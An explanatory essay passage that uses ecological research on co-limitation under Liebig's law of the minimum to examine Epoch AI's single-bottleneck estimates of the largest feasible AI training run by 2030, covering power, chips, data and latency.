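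The theory is so general that, with enough constraints, it can reproduce any curve that rises and gradually flattens, so a good fit to such a curve is weak evidence for it. It also assumes that cells use their resources optimally, which may not hold when growth is very slow or when a nutrient becomes toxic. It makes a more specific prediction about two nutrients: in simulations, reducing the ammonium supply lowered the later part of the glucose growth curve but left the first part unchanged. Yamagishi and Hatakeyama found the same pattern in yeast chemostat data from 1993, though they regard the match as qualitative and call for new experiments that vary carbon and nitrogen together.

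## Models of how organisms and communities adjust to scarcity

The hypothetical cell that can respire or ferment glucose benefits from extra glucose or extra protein because it can shift between the two processes. Whole plants can adjust too, by growing more roots when nitrogen is scarce or more leaves when light is scarce. In a community, species can replace one another, and over many generations microbes can evolve. These adjustments tend to relieve the worst shortage first. So even if an organism follows the law of the minimum exactly at any one moment, an experiment done after it has adjusted may show that several resources limit its growth.

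### Shifting effort between roots and leaves

Bloom, Chapin and Mooney developed this idea for plants in 1985 by analogy with economics. A business with too much of one input and too little of another can produce more by spending less on the first and more on the second. *Law of the Minimum Paradoxes* (Gorban, Pokidysheva and colleagues, 2009) summarises two of the four "theorems" from the analogy. One is that a plant should adjust its spending until the same outlay on any resource would bring the same increase in growth, so that all resources limit growth equally. The other concerns substituting one resource for another at what Bloom and colleagues called an exchange rate.

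Suppose a plant has one unit of effort to divide between roots, which collect nitrogen, and leaves, which collect light. If it spends x on roots and y on leaves, then

growth = min(2x, 3y), with x + y = 1

Splitting effort evenly between roots and leaves gives growth of min(1.0, 1.5) = 1.0 and wastes a third of the light. The best split is 0.6 on roots and 0.4 on leaves, which gives 1.2. Suppose an experimenter then adds as much nitrogen as 0.1 units of root effort would collect. If the plant keeps the same split, growth stays at 1.2 because light still limits it. But if the plant moves 0.04 units of effort from roots to leaves, growth rises to 1.32.

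The table shows the full factorial experiment. Each addition is worth 0.1 units of effort.

| Added | Growth with the old split | Growth after reallocation | New split (roots, leaves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| Nitrogen | 1.20 | 1.32 | 0.56, 0.44 |
| Light | 1.20 | 1.32 | 0.66, 0.34 |
| Both | 1.40 | 1.44 | 0.62, 0.38 |

The plant shows simultaneous co-limitation when its split is fixed and independent co-limitation when it can reallocate. An organism with a fixed split that follows the minimum rule can't show independent co-limitation. In the sandwich kitchen, reallocation would mean swapping surplus cheese for bread.

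Growth still plateaus, because the plant eventually has no root effort left to move to leaves. It reaches this point once the added nitrogen is worth 1.5 units of root effort. It then grows at 3.0, and more nitrogen has no effect.

Fertiliser can also make each unit of root effort more productive. If roots collect a per unit of effort and leaves collect b, the best split gives

1/growth = 1/a + 1/b

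This is the sum of reciprocals that Nijland and Schouls proposed for Liebscher's law, without the term for potential yield. A plant that follows the minimum rule and reallocates perfectly would therefore produce data that fit a competing rule. It would also respond to the less scarce nutrient, even on uniform ground. Such a response is evidence against the minimum rule only if the plant had no chance to adjust.

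### Why responses can stay unequal

Gleeson and Tilman (1992), in *Plant allocation and the multiple limitation hypothesis*, accepted that the theory predicts limitation by all resources at once. But they argued that enrichment experiments would rarely show strong responses to all of them, because resources differ in how hard they are to acquire and how much of them plants need, and because plants acquire several through the same organ.

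How strongly a resource limits growth depends on how much of it the plant needs and how much effort it takes to collect. In the example plant, growth rises by 5.8% if each unit of root effort collects 10% more nitrogen, but by only 3.8% if each unit of leaf effort collects 10% more light. For small changes, the limitation coefficients are 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the shares of effort. A plant that devotes only 2% of its effort to a resource, because it needs little of it or can collect it easily, has a coefficient of 0.02 for that resource. Even doubling what each unit of that effort collects would raise growth by only about 1%, which few field trials could detect. A plant may therefore balance its effort perfectly and still appear to have a single limiting resource.

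An organism has less room to adjust when one organ collects several resources. Suppose a plant's roots collect both nitrogen and phosphorus, and growth = min(2x, 2.5x, 3y), where 2.5x is the growth that phosphorus allows. Moving effort to the roots brings in more of both nutrients, so phosphorus always allows 25% more growth than nitrogen does. The plant can therefore balance nitrogen against light but not against phosphorus.

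Most of the experiments in the field counts of co-limitation tested nitrogen and phosphorus, both of which plants take up through their roots. Shifting effort between roots and leaves is therefore a poor explanation for the results. Plants would have to change how their roots take up each nutrient, or some other kind of adjustment would have to explain them.

### A theorem about adaptation

Gorban and colleagues proved a general version of Bloom, Chapin and Mooney's claim, for any number of shortages. They treat each shortage, like any other stress, as a harm of strength f. An organism has a total amount R of some protective resource. Spending r on a harm reduces it to f − ar, where a measures how well the protection works. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

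- Only the largest remaining harm affects fitness, which is the minimum rule restated in terms of harm.
- The organism can spend the protective resource on any of the harms.
- It spends the resource in the way that makes its fitness as high as possible.

Adaptation therefore makes the largest harms equal. Because only the worst harm counts, using the resource to reduce any other is wasteful, so the organism reduces the worst one until it equals the second worst. It then has to reduce both together until they equal the third, and so on until the resource runs out.

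For example, suppose an organism faces harms of 10, 7 and 4, and each unit of protection removes one unit of harm.

| Protective resource | Remaining harms | Number of limiting harms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 7, 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 8, 7, 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 6, 6, 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |

If Liebig's law holds for an organism placed in a random environment, it will seem to fail for one that has adapted to its environment. Gorban and colleagues call this the law of the minimum paradox. They compare adaptation to a cooper who repairs Liebig's barrel by starting with the shortest stave.

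They also proved a converse for harms that amplify each other. It applies when the organism is worse off halfway between any two combinations of harms than under the better of the two. The best plan then removes some harms completely, partially reduces at most one other and ignores the rest.

Suppose two harms of strength f₁ = 4 and f₂ = 3 do total damage of f₁ + f₂ + f₁f₂, which is 19, and the organism has 3 units of protection, each of which reduces one harm by 1. Reducing both harms to 2 leaves damage of 8. Using all the protection against the larger harm leaves harms of 1 and 3, for damage of 7. Removing the smaller harm leaves 4 and 0, for damage of 4. Both harms mattered at first, but after this adaptation only one does, as if the organism followed the law of the minimum.

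Gorban and colleagues call such harms synergistic, but their use of the term has little to do with a synergistic response to nutrients. Even Baule's product rule belongs with Liebig's law in their classification. Under Baule's rule, two nutrients that are each a quarter short allow 56% of full growth, while one that is half short allows 50%. An even spread of shortages therefore allows more growth, and adaptation should produce one.

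The mathematics is sound, but Gorban and colleagues' evidence that real organisms meet its assumptions is indirect. They argue that when one stress dominates, traits vary together across individuals, and that adaptation weakens these correlations. In one study of people who had moved to the Far North, they measured the activity of six enzymes in white blood cells and added up the correlation coefficients above 0.5. The total was 5.81 for 54 people who had fallen ill while adapting and 1.36 for 98 who had not. This agrees with the theory, but illness could make enzyme activities rise and fall together regardless of how the stresses combine.

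Gorban, Tyukina and colleagues give a more direct example in *Dynamic and Thermodynamic Models of Adaptation* (2021). Water fleas on an unbalanced diet may absorb less of the nutrient they have in excess and more of the scarce one, which leads to co-limitation. The converse result still needs a direct experimental test, according to the paper.

### Species that replace one another

A community can adjust to scarcity even if none of its members can. Suppose species A needs 2 units of nitrogen and 1 of phosphorus for each gram of growth, while species B needs 1 of nitrogen and 2 of phosphorus. Both follow the minimum rule strictly. With 30 units of each nutrient, A alone would grow to 15 grams and leave half the phosphorus unused. B alone would also grow to 15 grams and leave half the nitrogen. Together they can use up both nutrients and reach 20 grams, 10 of each species.

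| Added | Species A (g) | Species B (g) | Community (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 nitrogen | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| 6 phosphorus | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| 6 of each | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The community shows independent co-limitation. Extra nitrogen helps A, which then takes some of B's phosphorus, so B shrinks. As on the Texas prairie, the community's total doesn't show that one of the species has declined.

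The two species can coexist only if different nutrients limit them. If nitrogen limited both, the species that could survive on less would use it up until the other died out. *Alternative stable states in a model of microbial community* (2018) extends this to many carbon and nitrogen sources. In its model, each species obeys the minimum rule, and each nutrient can limit at most one species. Three carbon sources and two nitrogen sources can therefore support no more than five species, and in a community of five, each nutrient would limit one species. The model can also settle into different stable communities, so nutrient supply alone may not determine which nutrient limits which species.

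Danger, Daufresne and colleagues (2008), in *Does Liebig's law of the minimum scale up from species to communities?*, developed the argument with a model of this kind and tested it on bacteria in small laboratory ecosystems (microcosms). They found that communities, unlike single species, tended to adjust their ratio of elements to the ratio in the nutrients they received. In their account, some species die out and others coexist until the community uses its resources fully, which maximises its biomass and ensures co-limitation over a wide range of nutrient ratios.

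The result depends on diversity. A and B can use up both nutrients only if the supply contains between half and twice as much nitrogen as phosphorus. With 90 units of nitrogen and 30 of phosphorus, A displaces B, phosphorus limits A's growth, and 30 units of nitrogen go unused. A third species that needed even more nitrogen relative to phosphorus could use the surplus. A community with few species should therefore be limited by a single nutrient more often than a diverse one.

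Another group's results support the basic contrast. *Ecological stoichiometry and prokaryotic diversity* (LaPara, Funke and colleagues, 2008) reports that the composition of individual bacteria from lakes changed only slightly when the composition of their medium varied by orders of magnitude, while whole lake bacterial communities did not keep a fixed composition. The microbes that Egli describes are more flexible, so changes within species may add to the effect of species replacement in some communities.

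A match between a community's composition and its supply is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't by itself show that adding each nutrient would raise growth. Daufresne, Lacroix and colleagues (2008), in *Coexistence of algae and bacteria*, report more direct evidence of limitation from growing the two together. Nitrogen, phosphorus or both limited the algae once growth had levelled off, while carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus all limited the bacteria. Carbon alone might have seemed more likely to limit the bacteria, because they can't make their own organic carbon as algae do. Danger and colleagues' mechanism could explain the result if different bacteria were short of different nutrients.

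Species replacement explains the field counts of nitrogen and phosphorus co-limitation better than root growth does, because it doesn't require any plant to rebalance the two nutrients. It also fits Harpole, Sullivan and colleagues' finding that different nutrients favoured different grassland species, although uneven soil could contribute too.

### Selection on microbes

Evolution can adjust a single species in much the same way. Suppose the limitation coefficients for a microbe's growth rate are 0.9 for iron and 0.1 for nitrogen. A mutation that makes iron uptake 10% more effective raises growth by about 9%, while the same improvement for nitrogen raises it by about 1%, so the iron mutation spreads much faster. As cells get better at acquiring iron, its coefficient falls and the coefficient for nitrogen rises. Held and Manhart argue that this process would stop only when all resources limit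 the growth rate about equally. Under the strict minimum rule, selection is even more one-sided, since improving the uptake of a non-limiting nutrient has no benefit.

Australian breeders who selected wheat for yield had a similar effect on its use of nitrogen and water. In microbes, the argument applies mainly to growth rate. Selection doesn't always favour a high final yield, because a cell that uses nutrients sparingly may just leave more for its competitors. Held and Manhart suggest this may be why researchers report co-limitation of yield somewhat less often than co-limitation of rate.

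Evolution may also stop short of an even balance. The necessary mutations may not occur, or a mutation that improves the uptake of one nutrient may worsen the uptake of another. Gorban and colleagues describe a model that includes viruses that attack receptors on algae. Evolution towards co-limitation increases the algae population without viruses, but may reduce it when viruses are present. Manhart's *Evolution of microbial growth dynamics* considers species that feed on nutrients released by others. Selection should still generally lead to co-limitation, but the degree of co-limitation then reflects a balance between competition and cooperation.

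In *Evolutionary implications of Liebig's law of the minimum*, Warsi and Dykhuizen (2017) tested whether the limiting nutrient alone directs evolution by letting *E. coli* evolve for 400 generations in twelve chemostats. Four were short of nitrogen, four were short of magnesium, and four had low levels of both. In the last group, only magnesium limited growth at the start, as Liebig's law predicts. If magnesium alone directed their evolution, these four populations should have evolved like those short only of magnesium.

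Warsi and Dykhuizen grew bacteria in chemostats with little magnesium and either plentiful or scarce nitrogen. Where nitrogen was plentiful, unused ammonium built up. In three of the four chemostats where both nutrients were scarce, ammonium rose at first but fell after generation 72, which suggests that the bacteria had begun to use more nitrogen, though it later rose again in one of the three. Warsi and Dykhuizen then built a strain with two mutations that had appeared under magnesium shortage. The strain had a 4% advantage over its ancestor when only magnesium was scarce, but a 1% disadvantage when nitrogen was scarce too. When both were scarce, its genes for coping with nitrogen starvation were also more active than the ancestor's.

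This is good evidence that adapting to a shortage of one nutrient can leave growth limited by another. It is weaker evidence that evolution leads to equal limitation, since a fall in unused ammonium doesn't show that more ammonium would have increased growth. The 1% loss is also hard to explain. A nitrogen shortage could have cancelled the benefit of the mutations, but it should not have made them harmful, especially since the strain did as well as its ancestor when only nitrogen was scarce.

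### When adjustment fails

Adjustment takes time, so a sudden change can bring back single limitation. Suppose the plant with 0.6 units of effort on roots and 0.4 on leaves now gets only half as much nitrogen from each unit of root effort. Growth falls from 1.2 to min(0.6, 1.2) = 0.6, and extra light would not increase it. Once the plant has shifted to a split of 0.75 and 0.25, growth recovers to 0.75 and both resources limit it again. An experiment soon after the change would show single limitation, whereas one that gave the plant time to respond to each treatment would show independent co-limitation. Like species replacement, this delay may also help explain why independent co-limitation was more common in the longer of the 641 factorial experiments.

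Shifting effort may also lose more growth than it gains. After the experimenter adds nitrogen, reallocation raises the plant's growth from 1.20 to 1.32. If these are weekly rates and the shift causes a one-time loss of 0.4 units of growth, the plant needs a little over three weeks to make up the loss. If the extra nitrogen will last only two weeks, the plant grows more by keeping its old roots and leaves, and the nitrogen then has no effect on its growth.

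The theorem also requires a resource that the organism can spend on any of its shortages. If the protection in the example with harms of 10, 7 and 4 worked only against the weakest harm, five units would leave 10, 7 and 0, and the strongest harm alone would still limit the organism. Gorban, Smirnova and Tyukina (2009), in *Correlations, Risk and Crisis*, base their general-purpose resource on Hans Selye's "adaptation energy", which Selye inferred from experiments on animals under stress but could not measure. They interpret it as a pool of different resources that an organism can exchange for one another. How well the organism can adapt then depends on the exchange rate, the speed of exchange and the point at which exchange is no longer possible. They expect exchange to slow near that point, so an organism under severe stress may lose the ability to rebalance its resources when it most needs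 to.

A grassland experiment in Minnesota shows how several of these difficulties can occur together. Farrior, Tilman and colleagues (2013), in *Resource limitation in a competitive context determines complex plant responses*, planted 36 plots with 32 species. From 2007 to 2010 they gave the plots every combination of three nitrogen levels and two water levels. They then measured leaves and fine roots to see whether the plants had shifted growth between the two.

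Neither theory explained the results. Plants responded to both nitrogen and water, which contradicts the theory that only one resource limits growth at a time. If plants adjust until all resources limit them equally, they should grow fewer roots when given extra water, but where nitrogen was low, extra water led them to grow more fine roots. Leaf growth increased with nitrogen but not with water.

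Farrior and colleagues attribute this partly to timing. On a hot summer day, a plant can have all the water it needs in the morning, run short by midday and recover by evening. It can't regrow its roots that quickly, so its roots and leaves have to suit the whole season. In their model, added water shortens the part of the season when water limits growth and lengthens the part when light and nitrogen limit it. Extra roots then benefit the plant because they collect more nitrogen.

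Competition also changes which split is best. Suppose two neighbours share 10 units of nitrogen in proportion to their roots. A plant that doubles its roots while its neighbour does not raises its share from 5 units to 6.7. If both double their roots, each gets 5 units again, and the extra roots bring no extra nitrogen. Plants in competition may therefore grow more roots than would maximise their growth in isolation, which is a problem for any theory that assumes they maximise growth. Farrior and colleagues' model includes this competition and reproduces the pattern they observed. They conclude that a single resource may limit photosynthesis at any moment, but that the limiting resource changes during the season.

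## How the largest feasible AI training run is estimated

A single-bottleneck estimate applies the minimum rule to AI training. It estimates the largest run that each input would allow on its own, then takes the smallest of these as the largest feasible run. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a detailed example in August 2024. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* covers electric power, chips, data and latency (unavoidable delays in the computation).

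### What a training run uses

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, chips process text in batches, compare the model's predictions with the actual text, and adjust the parameters after each batch. The unit of text is the token, a word or part of a word. Each token takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter, so

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

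where FLOP is the number of operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. That makes about 4e25 FLOP, or 4 followed by 25 zeros.

The hardware gives the same number by another route:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days. Each chip can perform 1e15 operations per second in the number format Meta used, and at 40% of that speed, all of them together complete about 4e25 operations in that time. The first formula gives the largest training run possible with a given stock of data, and the second gives the largest possible with a given supply of chips and power.

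### The ceilings for 2030

The table shows Epoch's ceilings as 80% confidence intervals. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, a little more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The size of a stock of chips in H100-equivalents is the number of H100s that would match its total speed.

| Input | Available to one run by 2030 | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
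| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | – | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chips. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, which itself used roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-2's. The estimate is in the middle of the range that power would allow if training were spread across several sites. The largest runs in 2024 used about 5e25 FLOP and were growing fourfold a year. That trend would reach about 2e29 FLOP in 2030, so it could just about last until then.

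This forecast covered what would be technically possible in the United States. Epoch left open whether anyone would pay for such a run, and estimated that the chips would cost around $200 billion. The forecast also assumed that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts predicted, although a developer who planned three to five years ahead might get more power.

### Converting power and chips to FLOP

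In Epoch's middle case for power, US data centre capacity grows by 15% a year, from 40 GW in 2024 to about 90 GW in 2030. Other uses, such as cloud computing, take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied developer gets a third of that and uses 80% of its share for training, so one run can draw about 8 GW.

The range is wide partly because the 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers. About 11 GW would be left for AI if total capacity grew by 10% a year, and about 59 GW if it grew by 20%.

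An H100 draws about 1,700 watts once cooling and supporting equipment are included, and performs 2e15 operations per second in the 8-bit format that Epoch expected to become standard. Epoch also expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030. One gigawatt would then power the equivalent of 2.4 million H100s. At 40% of peak speed, these would complete about 3e28 FLOP in six months, so 8 GW would give 2.3e29, close to the headline figure.

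Epoch projected that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, constrained mainly by advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and by the production of high-bandwidth memory. In the middle case, a single run could use 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9e29 FLOP in a little over four months. Running them would take more than 40 GW even with the expected gains in efficiency. This is about five times the power available in Epoch's middle case, so power limits the size of a run before chips do.

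### Converting data and latency to FLOP

A larger dataset allows a larger run in two ways, because developers usually enlarge the model along with the data. Epoch used the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 tokens per parameter for the best results from a given amount of computation. The number of parameters is then tokens / 20, and

FLOP = 6 × (tokens / 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

The roughly 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web would therefore support a run of 7.5e28 FLOP. Images and video raise the total by an uncertain amount. Epoch assumed about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and counted each image or second as 22 tokens of text, which adds nearly as much data as the web's text. The plausible values ranged from 2 to 290 tokens per image or second.

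Squaring the tokens also magnifies the uncertainty. Epoch's highest estimate of the available data is about 50 times its lowest, so the highest estimate of the ceiling is about 2,600 times the lowest. (Epoch's summary gives a slightly lower range of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, but the ceiling in FLOP matches the range in the table.) The estimate excludes synthetic data, which models generate. Epoch thought synthetic data might remove the data ceiling, but that this would take a lot of computation.

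The latency ceiling exists because some steps can't happen at the same time. Each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, before the next batch can start. Adding chips doesn't remove these waits. It can lengthen them, because, as Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains, more chips in a run means more data to move between them each second. The shortest possible run is

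time = delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches

In one of Epoch's examples, a model with 700 trillion parameters has about 900 layers, and each layer delays each batch by at least 120 microseconds, so a batch takes about a tenth of a second. With 60 million tokens per batch, the model needs about 230 million batches, which take roughly nine months. This run would use 6e31 FLOP. If communication between servers raises the delay per layer to 400 microseconds, the largest possible run falls to 7e30 FLOP. Larger batches would allow a larger run, and the range in the table assumes that batch size can grow with model size.

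### Minimums and maximums inside the power ceiling

Epoch estimated the four ceilings separately and then compared them, but the power ceiling has a structure of its own:

power ceiling = max(one site, min(power across several sites, bandwidth between them))

A run spread over several sites needs both electricity and fast links, so the estimate takes the minimum of those two limits. It then takes the maximum of the single-site and multi-site results, because a developer will choose whichever allows the larger run.

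Bandwidth matters because the sites must exchange adjustments to every parameter after each batch. With just one of the best network switches available in 2024, each exchange for a 16-trillion-parameter model would take about 5 seconds. Only about 5 million batches would fit into 300 days, which would limit the run to 3e28 FLOP. But developers can install many switches side by side, and switches are getting faster. Epoch expected the links available in 2030 to allow 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP, so electricity would usually be the tighter limit.

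Comparing the middles of the ranges makes the forecast look safer than it is, because a run of 2e29 FLOP is feasible only if all four ceilings are at least that high. If the ranges follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a ceiling is high enough is about 50% for power, 80% for chips, 82% for data and nearly 100% for latency. The chance that all four are high enough would be about 33% if they were independent, or about 41% if chips were sufficient whenever power was. Epoch called a run of this size "likely", which is hard to derive from its own ranges, though it described the estimates behind them as conservative.

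### Correlated inputs

Epoch's ranges come from a simulation that draws each input at random many times. Some inputs tend to rise together, so Epoch built in correlations between them, which can range from −1 to 1. The table lists those involving power, chips or the length of a run. Epoch also set correlations of 0.7 between the stocks of text, images and video.

| Pair of inputs | Correlation | Epoch's reason |
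|---|---|---|
| Power growth and chip production growth | 0.5 | Investment in chips brings investment in power |
| Power growth and the largest single site | 0.5 | Large sites suggest faster growth in total power |
| Power growth and bandwidth between sites | 0.3 | Efforts to expand power probably extend to bandwidth |
| Run length and power growth | 0.5 | Scarce power makes developers train for longer |
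| Run length and chip production growth | 0.5 | Scarce chips make developers train for longer |
| Run length and chip efficiency growth | −0.7 | Slow improvement in chips makes longer runs worthwhile |

The two positive correlations for run length don't match the reasons given for them. If scarce power makes runs longer, fast growth in power should make them shorter, so the correlation should be negative. The same applies to chip production. The sign in the last row does match its reason. The two values of 0.5 therefore look like sign errors, either in the published table or in the model.

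If the error is in the model, it makes the power ceiling look more uncertain than it should. The size of a run depends on power multiplied by time. With a positive correlation, plentiful power tends to coincide with long runs and scarce power with short ones, which widens the range. For ranges of 2 to 45 GW and two to nine months, the top of the resulting range would be about 60 times the bottom with a correlation of 0.5 between power and time, and about 15 times with a correlation of −0.5. The real effect would be smaller, because power growth is only one of several things that determine the power available to a run. The middle of the range would hardly change, so the headline estimate of 2e29 doesn't depend on the sign of the correlation.

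### Later work on demand, run length and lead times

In *Scaling Intelligence*, a later paper written with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. Epoch based this demand forecast on past trends and cautioned that so much power may not be available. The paper also judged that AI data centres in the United States could plausibly exceed 50 GW by 2030, compared with 30 GW in the 2024 middle case. If one run could still use 26% of the total, it would have 13 GW, enough for about 4e29 FLOP in six months.

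Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, concluded in September 2025 that the trends could continue to the end of the decade. The largest models would then use 1,000 times the computation of the leading models of 2025. The largest runs were growing four- to fivefold a year while total AI computing capacity grew only 2.3-fold, but a single run used about 2.5% of that capacity. At those rates, one run's share would take three to four years to reach 26%, after which runs could grow only as fast as the total.

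Growth may slow before that. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that the largest will reach this length around 2027. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall from fourfold a year to about 2.5-fold, and after three years the largest run would be only a quarter of the size the old trend implied. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the computing power behind the largest runs is growing 2.4-fold a year, barely faster than the total stock of Nvidia chips. This slowdown affects the growth trend more than the estimated ceilings, because the 2024 model already capped runs at nine months.

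Lead times also limit the size of a training run. In a newsletter essay, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing capacity adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. A factory that investors approve at the end of 2026 would probably come too late for a run in 2030, but a data centre or power plant could still be ready. By this reckoning, most of the chips for a 2030 run will have to come from factories that already exist or are under construction.

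### Data centres and chips in late 2026

The 2024 forecast of 1 to 5 GW for a single site looks sound so far. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW for computing hardware. Cooling brings the total to roughly 1.2 GW, which is already above the low end of the forecast. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 GW for computing hardware in 2028. However, a training run may not use a whole site, and these capacity estimates could easily be off by a factor of 1.4.

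A data centre with more power doesn't always have more computing capacity. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, less than New Carlisle, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* calls Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data centre in a comparison of computing capacity. A forecast that converts gigawatts to FLOP with one average efficiency misses such differences.

Chip production is ahead of the middle case, in which one run uses 100 million H100-equivalents, about 26% of a world stock of nearly 400 million. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, which presents Epoch's data, manufacturers had sold 20.2 million by the end of 2025. Reaching that stock by the end of 2030 would require it to grow about 1.8-fold a year, well below the recent rate of 2.3-fold.

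A newer estimate of the power a single run could use comes from a forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, which anticipates training systems of 2 GW in 2028 and 5 GW between 2029 and 2031. At the efficiency Epoch assumed for 2030, 5 GW would allow about 1.5e29 FLOP in six months, slightly below the 2024 headline estimate. The power forecast is one commenter's judgement, which is much weaker evidence than a model with published inputs.

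### Reported shortages of chips and power

Observers disagree about which input is scarcest. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of training runs partly to a lack of chips. A run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 chips at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000 for all its work. The article also attributes the pause to researchers having found cheaper ways to improve models. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, instead names power grids as the real bottleneck, drawing on a November 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA).

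That report, the *World Energy Outlook*, projects that the world's data centres could use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Morales adds that 93 large AI sites have a planned capacity of around 50 GW. These plans are a poor guide to how much power developers will get. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) reports that the planned projects in some of the main markets would need more power than those markets now use at their peak.

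New gas plants are also a less certain way to power data centres without the grid than they seemed in 2024, when Epoch noted that developers could build them in under two years. Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency* reports that manufacturers have sold out of advanced gas turbines years in advance because few foundries can make the heat-resistant parts. The IEA still thinks on-site gas plants could supply data centres with 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States.

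Drawing on the grid instead also takes time. w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that regulatory delays are slowing grid connections and project approvals. Epoch noted in 2024 that new power plants in the United States were waiting about five years on average for a connection. Separate reports, Transformer's on chips and the IEA's on power, describe shortages of the two inputs that Epoch expected to run short first. But they don't show that both inputs limited the same developers at the same time.

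## What co-limitation research implies for estimates based on one bottleneck

Co-limitation research can help forecasters by suggesting mechanisms to look for and tests that tell them apart, but its findings about nutrients are not evidence about data centres. The ecologists did not study training runs, and Epoch AI estimated its ceilings from data on power, chips and text, not from ecology. Apart from the few points that a named source makes itself, every parallel between the two subjects is therefore an inference, and so is any arithmetic that combines figures from separate studies.

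### One budget and one calendar

A developer can shift money from chips to power, much as a plant can shift growth from roots to leaves. Epoch AI expects the power for a run's chips to cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. A run with $200 billion of chips would then need about $80 billion for power, or $280 billion in total. The same budget would buy 7.7% more computation if chips became 10% cheaper, or 2.9% more if power did. A developer limited only by money therefore gains when either becomes cheaper, even though every chip needs a fixed amount of power.

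This works only while money can buy more of both. Epoch AI notes that new transmission lines typically take about 10 years and that transformers can take up to two years to arrive. A developer waiting for a transformer can't get around the shortage by spending less on chips.

Time is another shared input. Training for nine months instead of six raises both the power ceiling and the chip ceiling by half. It doesn't change which of them is lower or raise the data ceiling. Epoch AI makes part of this argument, since it expects developers to train for longer when power or chips are scarce. But there may be little room to lengthen runs further. In its later work on power, Epoch AI expected run lengths to grow by only 10–20% a year until 2030, compared with 26–50% in the past. It left open whether developers would respond by buying more hardware or by letting growth slow.

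A theorem that Gorban and colleagues proved for organisms suggests that when developers can shift spending between inputs, the ceilings those inputs set on a training run should converge. Developers don't want to pay for chips they can't power, so they should spend on the worst shortage until another is just as bad. A shortage of both power and chips therefore doesn't show that the minimum rule has failed.

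### Computation that buys data

Some algae need zinc to take up carbon, so a shortage of zinc can limit their carbon supply. Data can depend on computation in a similar way, because a developer who runs out of text can generate more with an existing model. Epoch AI estimated, very roughly, that generating good enough text for a new model would take about as much computation as training on it. A run on purely synthetic text would then not be limited by data, but it could be only half as large as the power supply would otherwise allow.

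Mixing natural and synthetic text allows a larger training run. Suppose a developer has 400 trillion tokens of natural text and enough power for 2.3e29 FLOP in total. At 20 tokens per parameter, the natural text alone supports a run of 4.8e28 FLOP. If generating synthetic text takes as much compute as Epoch estimated, the developer can extend the dataset to about 730 trillion tokens and train with 1.6e29 FLOP, using the remaining 7e28 to generate text. The training run is then over three times the data ceiling but about 30% below the power ceiling, so an estimate based on either ceiling alone would be wrong.

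Epoch's estimate of the compute needed to generate useful synthetic text may be too low. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of up to 600 million parameters on text that a small language model had paraphrased. The paraphrases became less useful as the models and datasets grew, and Qin and colleagues extrapolate that they would be ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more. Epoch considered a different method, in which a frontier model reasons step by step to produce better text, so this result is a reason for caution but doesn't test Epoch's estimate directly.

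In its essay on lead times, Epoch AI argues that investors will prefer to expand in steps of perhaps tenfold, waiting to see the returns from one step before they pay for the next. Funding for the power and chips of a 2030 run would then depend on how well earlier models sell.

### Firms and halls that differ

Two ponds that are each short of a different nutrient can look, when taken together, like one pond short of both. The same could happen with AI developers. Suppose developer A can power 20 million H100-equivalents but has only 10 million, while developer B has 20 million but can power only 10 million. More chips would help A and more power would help B, so the industry as a whole would seem short of both, although each developer has only one bottleneck.

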